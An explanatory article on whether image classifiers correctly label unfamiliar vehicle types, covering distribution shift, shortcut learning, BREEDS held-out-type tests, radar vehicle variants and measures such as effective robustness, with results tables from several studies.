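# Image classifiers and unfamiliar vehicles: what a correct label on a new motorcycle shows about robustness to novelty

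## What makes a vehicle new to a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of categories, such as car, bicycle or motorcycle. Almost all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which learn to tell a car from a motorcycle from photographs that people have already labelled, rather than from hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Manufacturers bring out new vehicles every year, so a classifier in a traffic camera has to sort vehicles released after it was trained along with older ones.

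Suppose a team trains such a network on photographs of existing motorcycles. Two years later a manufacturer launches a new model, and the network correctly labels a street photograph of it "motorcycle", although the training data contained no pictures of that model. What this shows about the network's robustness to novelty depends largely on what "new" means, and the launch date is a weaker guide to that than it may seem.

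### Training, probabilities and the held-out test

A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, takes a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels: with one number each for red, green and blue at every pixel, that makes 30,000 numbers. From these the network computes one score for each category on its list, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If category i has the score s_i, its probability is

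p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where the sum runs over all the categories. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, derives the formula from two requirements, that no probability be negative and that they add up to one, together with the principle that the probabilities should otherwise stay as undecided as the scores allow. Say the scores are 3 for motorcycle, 1 for bicycle and 0 for car. The probabilities come out at about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. The largest one decides the label, and its size is the network's confidence. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the intended meaning of that number as the probability that the label is correct; whether it lives up to the meaning is a matter of calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of answers that are correct.

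Training usually measures how wrong an output is with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the photograph shows a motorcycle and 2.17 if it shows a bicycle. The training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection. Because the loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, any pattern in the pixels that raises that probability lowers the loss, whether or not a person would consider the pattern part of a motorcycle.

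A low loss on the training photographs proves little by itself because, as Hanada explains, a network could memorise them. Engineers therefore set some labelled photographs aside before training, as a test set, and measure accuracy on those. Hanada warns that people often try several designs and keep the one with the best test score, which fits their choice to the test set, so careful teams choose between designs using another held-out collection, the validation set.

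Researchers usually split photographs at random into training and test sets. The classifier has not been trained on the test photographs, but they come from the same pool as the training photographs. The same model of motorcycle can therefore appear in both sets, perhaps in two pictures that one owner took on the same afternoon. A high score on such a test is good evidence that the classifier handles new photographs, but rather weak evidence about how it handles new motorcycles.

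### The ways a motorcycle can be new

A category is the broad label the classifier must give, here "motorcycle". A type is a kind within the category, such as one manufacturer's model.

A vehicle is least new to a classifier when the training data already contained its type and only the photograph is new. A new type of ordinary design is newer. It still has two wheels in line, a tank, an engine, a seat and handlebars, but the headlamp and paint are different. A vehicle with a new arrangement of parts is newer still. An electric motorcycle may have no exhaust pipe or visible cylinders, an enclosed one has a roof and a windscreen, and a three-wheeled one doesn't have the outline most people would draw for a motorcycle.

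A familiar motorcycle can also appear in an unfamiliar kind of picture. The photographer may have stood on a bridge directly above it, or it may be lying on its side in a river. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night, when contrast and brightness differ throughout the picture. The camera can change too. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) list a changed measurement system among the reasons data drift away from what a model learned on. A photograph from a low-resolution traffic camera would be an example, even if the motorcycle were the best-selling one in the training set.

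*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests several kinds of novelty separately. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution, meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data.) It covers ten categories, including motorbikes, and each test photograph is meant to differ from the training data in only one respect. The team searched the web with phrases such as "motorbike+batman" and discarded pictures that were unusual in more than one way. For shape and viewpoint, they also split an existing annotated collection so that the training and test portions had no shapes or viewpoints in common. For occlusion, they pasted animals, plants and people over the objects. Three annotators then removed training photographs that looked too much like the test ones.

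| What is new in the picture | Motorbike test images | Accuracy of ResNet-50, all ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the photograph itself | 279 | 83.9% |
| Viewpoint | 193 | 76.1% |
| Weather | 154 | 71.5% |
| Shape | 111 | 68.7% |
| Texture | 71 | 67.6% |
| Surroundings | 83 | 65.1% |
| Occlusion | 396 | 58.5% |

ResNet-50 is a standard network but old and small compared with current ones, so the differences between the rows matter more than the absolute accuracies. Unseen shape, the nearest thing in the table to an unseen type, lowered its accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Unfamiliar surroundings lowered it by about 19, even though the object itself was unchanged. When Zhao and colleagues combined the two, accuracy fell by 40 points to 44.0 per cent, a larger drop than the 34 points expected from adding the separate losses. A newly launched motorcycle in a street photograph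 may well be new in several ways at once, and a single correct or incorrect label does not show which of them the network had to handle.

The same paper points out that data can be out-of-distribution only relative to some reference set of training data. Whether a picture is new therefore depends on the training set, not on when the vehicle was made. A motorcycle launched last month with the frame, tank and forks of its predecessor is barely new to a network trained on thousands of pictures of that predecessor, while a steam motorcycle from the 1890s may be entirely new to it. The recent launch date guarantees that no photograph of the finished machine is in the training data, but not that similar machines are missing from it. The reference set is somewhat unclear even in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, since they started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than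 a million labelled web photographs, and then trained it further on their own collection. A shape absent from their collection could have been present in ImageNet.

### Unseen types and objects of no known category

All the machines so far are motorcycles, so the classifier's list of labels includes a correct one. From here on, "unseen type" means a type that was absent from the training data but whose category was present. If the only labels are car, bicycle and motorcycle, none is correct for a jet ski, yet softmax will still divide a total probability of one among those three. Valdenegro-Toro uses the term "closed-set assumption" for the premise that no classes exist beyond those in the training data.

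Researchers use different terms for this difference. Tamang and colleagues use "covariate shift" for cases where the appearance changes but the correct label does not, such as a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. They use "semantic shift" for cases where the input belongs to a new class, such as a fox given to a classifier for cats and dogs. The new motorcycle is an example of covariate shift in this scheme. Valdenegro-Toro counts both as out-of-distribution (OOD). If the training set has only certain breeds of dog, the missing breeds are out-of-distribution, and so are foxes, ducks and houses. An "OOD result" can therefore be about either situation, although a good classifier should label the unseen motorcycle and decline to label the jet ski. Declining is the task of novelty detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data.

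### How far from the training examples, and in which direction

Sorting pictures into "in" and "out" of the distribution is too coarse for the motorcycle. Seth Herd (2026) argues this with an example about forks in *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on how AI systems carry ethical judgements over to new situations. The forks are an analogy, but Herd did work in a laboratory that trained a network to recognise common objects, starting around 2002.

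Herd compares the training data to an island. In the example, the training set contains photos of several forks, taken from various angles and under various lights. Test photos with held-out combinations of those angles and lights are still on the island. A new fork of similar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the shore. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table with a lamp behind it, is far out to sea because its material, number of tines, viewing angle and lighting all differ from those in the training photos.

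Suppose the training forks have three or five tines and the test fork has four. Herd calls this a lake because training examples surround the test case, but none is close to it in one dimension that matters. A network that had learned to identify forks by their tines and handle would classify it correctly. Now suppose the training forks have three to five tines and the test fork has two or six. Herd calls this a bay. The material, overall shape and angles are familiar, but the number of tines is outside the training range. Herd expects networks to get such cases wrong quite often, and notes that people might also hesitate over whether the object is "really" a fork. Herd suggests deciding how edge cases should be classified, then adding more of them to the training data.

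The essay classifies test cases but reports no error rates for them. Its categories apply well to motorcycles. A new photograph of a known type is inland. Next year's version of a popular commuter bike is near the shore. If the training data had bare-framed motorcycles and ones with full bodywork, a half-covered one falls between them, in the lake. A three-wheeler with an ordinary engine, seat and handlebars, photographed at the kerb in daylight, is in the bay because only its wheel count falls outside the training examples. An enclosed electric three-wheeler seen from above by a night-vision camera is out at sea.

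If the people writing the labels have never decided whether a machine with two front wheels counts as a motorcycle, the classifier has no correct answer to give. A half-covered motorcycle is clearly still a motorcycle. It makes sense to count errors on these two kinds of case separately, because a disputed label can make a network look better or worse than it is.

Herd also distinguishes dimensions that should change the classifier's answer from those that should not. The number of tines is relevant to whether an object is a fork, but the pattern on its surface is not, so training on forks with many surface patterns is a way to teach the network to ignore pattern. For a motorcycle, the equivalents of surface pattern would be paint colour and background.

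### Distribution shift, shortcuts and robustness

A distribution is the pattern of how often different pictures and labels occur together. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data a model learned from and that of the data it is later used on. Tamang and colleagues write the case without shift as P_train(X,Y) = P_test(X,Y), where X is the picture and Y is the label. When everyone agrees that a new vehicle is a motorcycle, the pictures change but the rule connecting picture to label, P(Y|X), stays the same. A shift is a property of whole collections, and one photograph of one motorcycle is only a single draw, so measuring how accuracy changes takes many photographs.

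A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine whether an object belongs to the category. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons, in images where the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out images made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer followed the pattern, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what they looked like. A rule based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller) would have passed the original test, so testing on a random split cannot show which rule a network has learned. In photographs of vehicles, the road could be a similar shortcut. *Trustworthy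 Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives a highway in the background as a misleading cue for "car" and the body of the car as a sound one.

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that work on data like the training data and fail on data that differ systematically. The definition here is based instead on the feature the rule uses, because a shortcut need not fail on every new object. If the new motorcycle has that feature, the classifier labels it correctly and the shortcut goes unnoticed.

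A classifier is robust to a particular distribution shift if it maintains its accuracy under that shift. In the table above, ResNet-50 handled new viewpoints well but new surroundings badly, so a claim that a classifier is robust needs to specify the shift.

The correct label on the new motorcycle could have three explanations, and more than one may be true. The network may have learned to rely on the features that make something a motorcycle, which the new machine has. It may have learned a shallow feature, such as a texture, a single part or a kind of background, that the new machine happens to share with the motorcycles in the training data. Or the training data may have been so broad that they already included very similar machines, so the newly released motorcycle was hardly new to the network.

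## How performance on unseen types is measured

Testing accuracy on unseen types requires photographs of many such types and some assurance that the training data contained none of them. Manufacturers don't launch new types of vehicle fast enough to supply these, so researchers usually take an existing collection, keep some of its types out of the training data and test the network on those types.

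### Hiding types from the network

*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) introduced a version of this test that many later studies reuse. The name refers to dog breeds. A network that learned "dog" from poodles and terriers should also label a Dalmatian "dog". The photographs come from ImageNet, whose thousand labels are mostly narrow, such as "minibus", "moped" and "fire engine". Santurkar and colleagues treated each label as a type and grouped the types into categories, so they did not have to label new photographs.

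ImageNet's labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy by meaning, and things with related meanings can look nothing alike. WordNet groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings", for example. An earlier attempt to group the labels automatically had produced a category, "instrumentality", that contained fire engines, woks and hard discs, which a network could not be expected to group by appearance. Santurkar and colleagues therefore edited the hierarchy by hand. They deleted entries that convey nothing visual and moved others until entries at the same depth were about equally specific. They also left each entry with a single parent, so that no type could belong to two categories.

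The rest of the procedure is mechanical:

1. Pick a depth in the hierarchy. Every entry at that depth with enough types under it becomes a category.
2. Draw the same number of types at random for each category, and split them at random into two halves.
3. Train the network on photographs of the first half, with only the category as the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out photographs of the types it trained on. This is the ordinary test.
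5. Measure its accuracy on photographs of the other half, the unseen types.

Both sets of test photographs come from ImageNet, so the comparison involves no change of website or labelling procedure. The networks also started from random parameters, unlike those of Zhao and colleagues, so the hidden types were absent from their training, except for the occasional police van in the background of another picture. The split cannot separate a vehicle from its usual surroundings. Forklifts mostly work in warehouses and fire engines on streets, so a network may mislabel a forklift because of the warehouse floor rather than the vehicle itself.

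Santurkar and colleagues made four tasks this way. Entity-13 has 13 very broad categories, such as bird, garment and wheeled vehicle, with 20 types in each. Entity-30 goes one level finer, with 30 categories of eight types. Living-17 covers only living things and Non-living-26 only other objects. These last two have four types per category, which means that the network learns each category from just two. Vehicles with wheels appear in three of the tasks:

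| Category | Task | Types in the training data | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled vehicle | Entity-13 | snowplow, trailer truck, racer, shopping cart, unicycle, motor scooter, passenger car, minibus, jeep, recreational vehicle | jinrikisha, golf cart, tow truck, ambulance, bullet train, fire engine, horse cart, streetcar, tank, Model T |
| Motor vehicle | Entity-30 | limousine, school bus, moped, convertible | trailer truck, beach wagon, police van, garbage truck |
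| Car | Non-living-26 | racer, Model T | police van, ambulance |
| Bus | Non-living-26 | trolleybus, minibus | school bus, recreational vehicle |
| Truck | Non-living-26 | fire engine, pickup | tractor, forklift |

The moped and the motor scooter were both assigned to the training half, so none of these tasks includes an unseen type of motorcycle. The gaps between training and test types are also much larger than the gap between one year's motorcycle and the next. For example, a network trained only on fire engines and pickups as trucks has to recognise a forklift, which is well off Herd's island of training examples. Some of the labels are also disputable. Many people would hesitate to call a recreational vehicle a bus, but a network that didn't use that label would be marked wrong.

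### How far accuracy fell

Santurkar and colleagues trained six standard networks on each task. Accuracy on unseen types was more than 30 percentage points lower than on familiar ones in most cases. These are the figures for ResNet-50:

| Task | Familiar types | Unseen types | Share of accuracy kept | Unseen types, after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 68% | 79.3% |
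| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 57% | 77.6% |
| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 63% | 86.0% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 47% | 76.6% |

The task with separate categories for cars, buses and trucks had the largest drop, 46 points. Santurkar and colleagues warn against ranking the tasks by difficulty, because the tasks also differ in the number of categories and the number of training pictures per category. Within a task, the drop varied widely between categories, perhaps because some categories are broader than others.

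Guessing among 26 categories would give an accuracy of about 4 per cent, so 42 per cent is well above chance. What these networks had learned about a category extended to its other types, but only part of the time. The age of the networks does not seem to be the main problem, because Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, repeated Living-17 and Non-living-26 with architectures that included newer ones and still found drops of 29 to 39 points.

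Networks that were more accurate on familiar types also tended to keep a larger share of their accuracy on unseen ones. So progress on familiar types brought some progress on unseen ones, though even the best of the six networks lost a great deal of accuracy.

Accuracy on unseen types also depends on how the types are divided between training and testing. Santurkar and colleagues compared the random split with an easier one, in which training and test types were close relatives in the hierarchy, and a harder one, in which they were distant relatives. Accuracy on familiar types was much the same in every split, but accuracy on unseen types varied drastically and was lowest in the harder split. A typical new motorcycle model has very close relatives in the training data, so the 30-point drops probably overstate how much accuracy would fall on it.

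The last column of the table shows accuracy after retraining only part of the network. Most layers of a classifier of this kind turn the picture into a list of features, and the last layer combines those features into one score per category. Santurkar and colleagues froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer on photographs of the previously unseen types. Accuracy on Non-living-26 rose from 41.8 to 76.6 per cent. The earlier layers must therefore already have produced features that distinguish, say, a forklift from a bus, and much of the original failure came from how the last layer weighted them. Networks trained on those types from the start did better still. Because the types are no longer unseen after retraining, the higher figure does not measure how well a network classifies a new type of vehicle without such help.

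### The comparison with people

A drop in accuracy would mean little if the categories made no visual sense. To check that they did, Santurkar and colleagues gave a simplified form of the test to workers on the crowdsourcing site MTurk.

Each person saw two groups of 20 photographs, all of types from the training half. One group might contain fire engines and pickups and the other trolleybuses and minibuses. The person then sorted 12 more photographs into the two groups. These showed unseen types in the main version and familiar types in a control version. The category names were hidden so that people would have to work from the pictures. Someone told to separate trucks from buses can use their knowledge that a tractor is not a bus, whereas the network has only its training photographs.

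People's accuracy dropped only slightly on the unseen types, and on Entity-30 and Living-17 the difference was within the margin of error. Santurkar and colleagues scored their best network, a DenseNet-121, on the same two-way choices, counting it right when it gave the correct category a higher probability than the alternative. The network clearly beat the people on familiar types but did worse than them on unseen types.

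Hiding the names doesn't remove what people know, however. Most adults who see a page of pickups and fire engines will think "trucks" without a heading, and they have seen forklifts before. The human results are good evidence that the categories are coherent and that the hidden types have a correct answer, but weaker evidence of how well people would classify vehicles as new to them as the forklift was to the network.

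### An earlier test with a vehicle category

The idea of holding out types is slightly older than BREEDS. In an appendix to *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) included a test of what they call "subtype robustness". They chose 25 broad categories by hand, including "vehicle". Types in the usual thousand-label ImageNet counted as seen, while unseen types were those found only in ImageNet-22K, a much larger collection that contains the smaller one.

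Hendrycks and Dietterich took networks that had already learned the thousand labels and retrained only the last layer, on seen types, to output one of the 25 categories. All of the networks were noticeably less accurate on unseen types. Better architectures improved accuracy on both seen and unseen types, but hardly any network departed from the general trend. Because the networks had first learned to tell a thousand narrow types apart, the result makes it harder to attribute the BREEDS drops to training with coarse labels alone.

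An earlier version of the same paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), reports exact figures from a smaller experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 20 categories of five types each. The researchers held out one, two, three or four types per category, trained the network on the rest and averaged the results. The network chose the wrong category for 13.2 per cent of pictures of known types and 59.7 per cent of pictures of held-out types. The second figure describes a rather extreme case, because pictures this small show little detail and, when four types were held out, the network had learned each category from a single type.

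### New variants of known military vehicles

In all these tests, the unseen types differ considerably from the training types. A new motorcycle is more often a revised version of an old one. The closest match to that case comes from military radar.

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image of the ground from the echoes of radar pulses sent out by a moving aircraft. Most research on recognising vehicles in these images uses one collection, MSTAR, which *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) surveys in detail. MSTAR covers ten models of ground vehicle, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry vehicle and a bulldozer, in images of 128 by 128 pixels taken from all sides. The category is the vehicle's model, such as "T-72". For a few models, the collection includes several individual vehicles, identified by serial number, that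 differ in their details. These variants serve as the types.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran two tests in *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition*. The training data for both contained one T-72 (number 132), one BMP-2 (number 9563), a BRDM-2 patrol car and a BTR-70 personnel carrier. The configuration test used five other T-72s, which differed in features such as fuel containers and other external accessories. The version test used five more T-72s and two more BMP-2s, with similar overall structure but different local details. A motorcycle with panniers and a tall windscreen would be a new configuration in this sense, and next year's model with a redesigned tank and exhaust would be a new version.

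| Test | A-ConvNet, an established radar network | Range across eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, ten vehicles | 98.1% | 94.9–99.6% |
| New configurations, four vehicles | 96.7% | 90.8–98.5% |
| New versions, four vehicles | 96.3% | 88.6–98.4% |

These losses are small compared with the 30 points or more in BREEDS, and they fit the finding that close relatives are easier. But the table makes the networks look better than they are, because in the variant tests the network chooses among four labels, and the T-72 is the only tank. It can label an unfamiliar T-72 correctly as long as the tank looks more like the known T-72 than like an infantry vehicle, a patrol car or a personnel carrier.

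*Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports much worse results for a network trained on all ten vehicles. The network's accuracy on the T-72 fell from 93.4 per cent for the variant used in training to 71.6 per cent for the others, and on the BMP-2 from 80.5 to 67.7 per cent. The longer list of labels includes a second tank, the T-62, which probably explains part of the difference from Li and colleagues' results, although the two experiments also used different networks. The other labels matter for the motorcycle too. A network that chooses between "motorcycle", "car" and "bicycle" can label a redesigned motorcycle correctly with much less evidence than one that also has "moped" and "motor scooter" on its list.

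MSTAR results are hard to compare across papers. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 33 different set-ups for tests under changed conditions. They also report that the background correlates so strongly with the vehicle that methods can score well even when the vehicle is missing from the picture.

### Relative accuracy and effective robustness

Each result so far is a pair of accuracies, one for familiar types and one for unseen types. When two networks differ on both, it is not obvious which is more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one network that falls from 80 to 75 per cent under a distribution shift and another that falls from 90 to 76. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted test, but it started ten points ahead and dropped by 14 points rather than five.

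Santurkar and colleagues deal with this by division:

relative accuracy = accuracy on the shifted test / accuracy on the ordinary test

The two networks in the example have relative accuracies of 94 and 84 per cent. The "share of accuracy kept" in the ResNet-50 table above is also relative accuracy.

Relative accuracy can rise because its denominator, accuracy on familiar types, falls. Santurkar and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which a model trains on pictures with tiny alterations chosen to cause mistakes. With the stronger of two settings, ResNet-50's accuracy on the familiar types of Entity-30 fell from 89.3 to 86.6 per cent, while its accuracy on unseen types stayed at about 51 per cent. Its relative accuracy therefore rose from 57 to 59 per cent.

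Taori and colleagues propose a different measure, effective robustness. It rests on the regularity that a network's ordinary accuracy usually predicts its shifted accuracy quite well. Write acc₁ for a network's accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ for its accuracy on the shifted one. The effective robustness of a network f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard network whose ordinary accuracy is x. To find β, Taori and colleagues took 78 networks that had trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness and fitted a straight line to their accuracies, after a transformation:

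logit β(x) = w · logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The fit determines w and b. The logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, stretches the scale near 100 per cent, where one more point of accuracy is harder to gain. A network on the line has an effective robustness of zero, and a positive value means the network does better under the shift than expected from its ordinary accuracy.

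The two measures can disagree, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that for standard networks w = 1 and b = −ln 4, which amounts to dividing the odds of a correct answer by four when the vehicles are of unseen types. A network with an ordinary accuracy of 90 per cent has odds of 9 to 1. A quarter of that is 2.25 to 1, or 69.2 per cent. A network at 80 per cent has odds of 4 to 1, which become even odds, or 50 per cent. Now take two particular networks:

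| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar types | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy on unseen types | 68% | 56% |
| Relative accuracy | 76% | 70% |
| Accuracy expected on unseen types, β | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Effective robustness | −1.2 points | +6.0 points |

A is the more robust network by relative accuracy, but B is more robust by effective robustness. A city choosing between them for its traffic cameras should take A, because it labels more of the new vehicles correctly. A researcher might be more interested in B. Something in its design or training raises its accuracy on new vehicles six points above what its ordinary accuracy predicts, and that might also help a network as accurate as A.

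Taori and colleagues saw that effective robustness (ρ) could mislead if used alone, since a change to a network might raise it while lowering both ordinary and shifted accuracy. They therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy after the change minus the shifted accuracy before it. On one test with neighbouring frames of video, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points. On average, these networks did better on the shifted test than their poor ordinary accuracy suggested, but worse than the networks they had started from.

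*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) applied effective robustness to unseen types by testing generative classifiers on Living-17 and Entity-30. These classifiers model what pictures of each category look like, then choose the category that best accounts for a given picture. At a given accuracy on familiar types, they were more accurate on unseen types than the networks in the original BREEDS paper, and the advantage was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. The researchers trained them from scratch on the same training sets as the original networks, so differences in training data cannot explain the advantage.

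The measure is reliable only if the prediction β is accurate, and the regularity behind β can break down. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares two ways of adapting networks already trained on other images, and tests them under ten distribution shifts, including Living-17 and Entity-30. Updating the whole network gave an average accuracy of 85.1 per cent on the ordinary tests and 59.3 per cent on the shifted ones. Training only a new last layer gave 82.9 per cent on the ordinary tests but 66.2 per cent on the shifted ones, about seven points higher, so in this setting ordinary accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy under shift.

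### Networks that learned from different photographs

In Taori and colleagues' survey of 204 networks, the main ones with positive effective robustness on differently collected test sets had trained on far more data than the rest. This may not show that more data makes networks robust. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) argues that the measure cannot support comparisons between networks with different training data when it relies on a single ordinary test.

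The invented rule from the example above can illustrate the problem. Suppose one team trains a network on manufacturers' studio pictures of vehicles, another trains one on street photographs, and the ordinary test consists of studio pictures. The street network has little experience of studio pictures, so it gets only 80 per cent on that test. It gets 66 per cent on unseen types. The rule predicts 50 per cent on unseen types from a test score of 80, so the street network's effective robustness seems to be 16 points. But the same network gets 90 per cent on held-out street photographs. If the same rule holds there, the predicted score is 69.2 per cent and the effective robustness is −3.2 points. The network's answers on the unseen types are the same in both calculations, but the studio test was unsuitable for this network and set the expectation too low.

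Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real networks. They compared 36 networks trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned images. The YFCC networks were CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text and can then label a picture by choosing the category name that fits it best. The shifted test was ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of ImageNet's test set. The YFCC networks mostly came out as more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet networks did when the ordinary test was made from YFCC.

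Their correction is to use two ordinary tests, one for each source of training data, and to predict the shifted accuracy from both:

logit β(x, y) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b

Here x is a network's accuracy on the first ordinary test and y is its accuracy on the second. Effective robustness is again the network's accuracy on the shifted test minus the predicted accuracy. The predictions now lie on a plane instead of a line. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained networks on each source and on mixtures of the two in various proportions. The captioned collections have no category labels, so the researchers made the second test by matching captions to the names of ImageNet's categories.

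Most of the apparent advantage then disappeared. Averaged over four shifted tests, effective robustness fell from 2.6 points to 0.8 for the YFCC networks and from 6.0 points to zero for networks trained on LAION, another captioned collection. The largest drop, from 22.6 points to 1.3, was for ready-made LAION models from the OpenCLIP project. The two-test prediction was also far more accurate. On ImageNet-R, a test of unusual renderings, the single ordinary test explained 22 per cent of the variation in shifted accuracy among the ImageNet and LAION networks, while the pair explained 98 per cent.

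These networks can do well under distribution shift even when the value is near zero. Shi and colleagues accept that a CLIP model with enough training data can reach high accuracy on the shifted tests, but they argue that its accuracy on the two ordinary tests already predicts this, so there is no extra robustness to explain. A traffic authority that wants new motorcycles labelled correctly has no reason to care whether the accuracy was predictable, but someone who wants to know whether a training method teaches a network to handle novelty has to separate the effect of the method from that of the photographs used in training.

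The correction has limits, several of which Shi and colleagues list. It assumes that the two sources of training data resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted test. None of their four shifted tests consists of deliberately held-out types, so the result may not carry over to a BREEDS-style split. The correction also requires knowing all the data each network trained on. When a company keeps its training data private, outsiders cannot build the matching ordinary test or check whether the types in the shifted test were absent from training.

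## The case that the network has learned the category

A network that had only memorised its training vehicles would do no better than chance on new types. In BREEDS, ResNet-50 did far better than chance, even on the task where it lost the most accuracy. The simplest explanation is that it had learned something about each category that also applies to types outside its training data.

The case gets stronger if the accuracy gains engineers have made over the years on ordinary tests also carry over to unfamiliar photographs. Gains that came from exploiting quirks of the test photographs should vanish on photographs from elsewhere. If the gains persist, the networks must have learned something more general, and knowledge of the categories is the obvious candidate.

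### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing designs on the same ImageNet test photographs for almost ten years, so the designs could have become fitted to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, therefore collected 10,000 new photographs, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Shi and colleagues later used this collection, ImageNet-V2, as a shifted test.

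The team searched the photo site Flickr, as ImageNet's makers had, and kept to pictures uploaded in a similar period. Workers on MTurk then looked at grids of 48 candidates for one label and selected the ones that showed it. At least ten people judged each picture, and the share who selected it was its "selection frequency". The grids also included photographs from the original test set, so the team could measure their selection frequencies too. It then drew ten new photographs per label, matching the spread of selection frequencies in the original test set.

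Every classifier lost accuracy, typically 11 or 12 points.

| Classifier | Original test | New test | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 → 65 |

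The ranking hardly changed. A straight line describes the relation between the two scores quite well, in percentage points:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of competition had fitted the networks to the old photographs, the latest networks should have lost the most accuracy on the new test, but they lost slightly less than the others. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by about the same amount.

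They suspect that the drop comes from small differences in how people selected the pictures. To see how much selection matters, they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. On photographs that at least 70 per cent of workers had selected, average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test. On the ten most often selected photographs per label, it was 2.1 points higher. Progress carried over to new photographs, but average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three sets depending on how readily people had picked the pictures, even though the labels were correct in all three.

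The new test uses new photographs but not a new generation of vehicles, so it doesn't cover the case of a new motorcycle. Recht and colleagues note that cars had changed a good deal since the late 2000s, when ImageNet's makers gathered their pictures, and they restricted the upload dates of the new photographs partly to avoid that difference.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined how far this regularity extends. They trained more than 3,000 classifiers, from logistic regression to large neural networks, and tested each on ordinary data and on data with a distribution shift. They plotted each classifier as a point on a chart, with accuracy on the ordinary data on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the shifted data on the vertical axis.

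Both axes use the probit scale, a close relative of the logit in the formula for effective robustness. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes about 2. With Φ⁻¹ for the probit, and acc₁ and acc₂ for ordinary and shifted accuracy as before, the fitted line is

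Φ⁻¹(acc₂) = u · Φ⁻¹(acc₁) + v

where the data determine u and v. The rebuilt ImageNet shows why the scale helps. The untransformed line above gives the Fisher-vector method 18.8 per cent on the new test, well short of the 24.1 per cent it actually got. A line on the probit scale through just PNASNet and AlexNet gives about 25 per cent.

The line fit very closely for many kinds of shift. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in (transformed) shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

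| Training data | Shifted test | Classifiers | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, tiny photographs in ten categories | Same categories, pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog over the pictures | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-rendered objects | Changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
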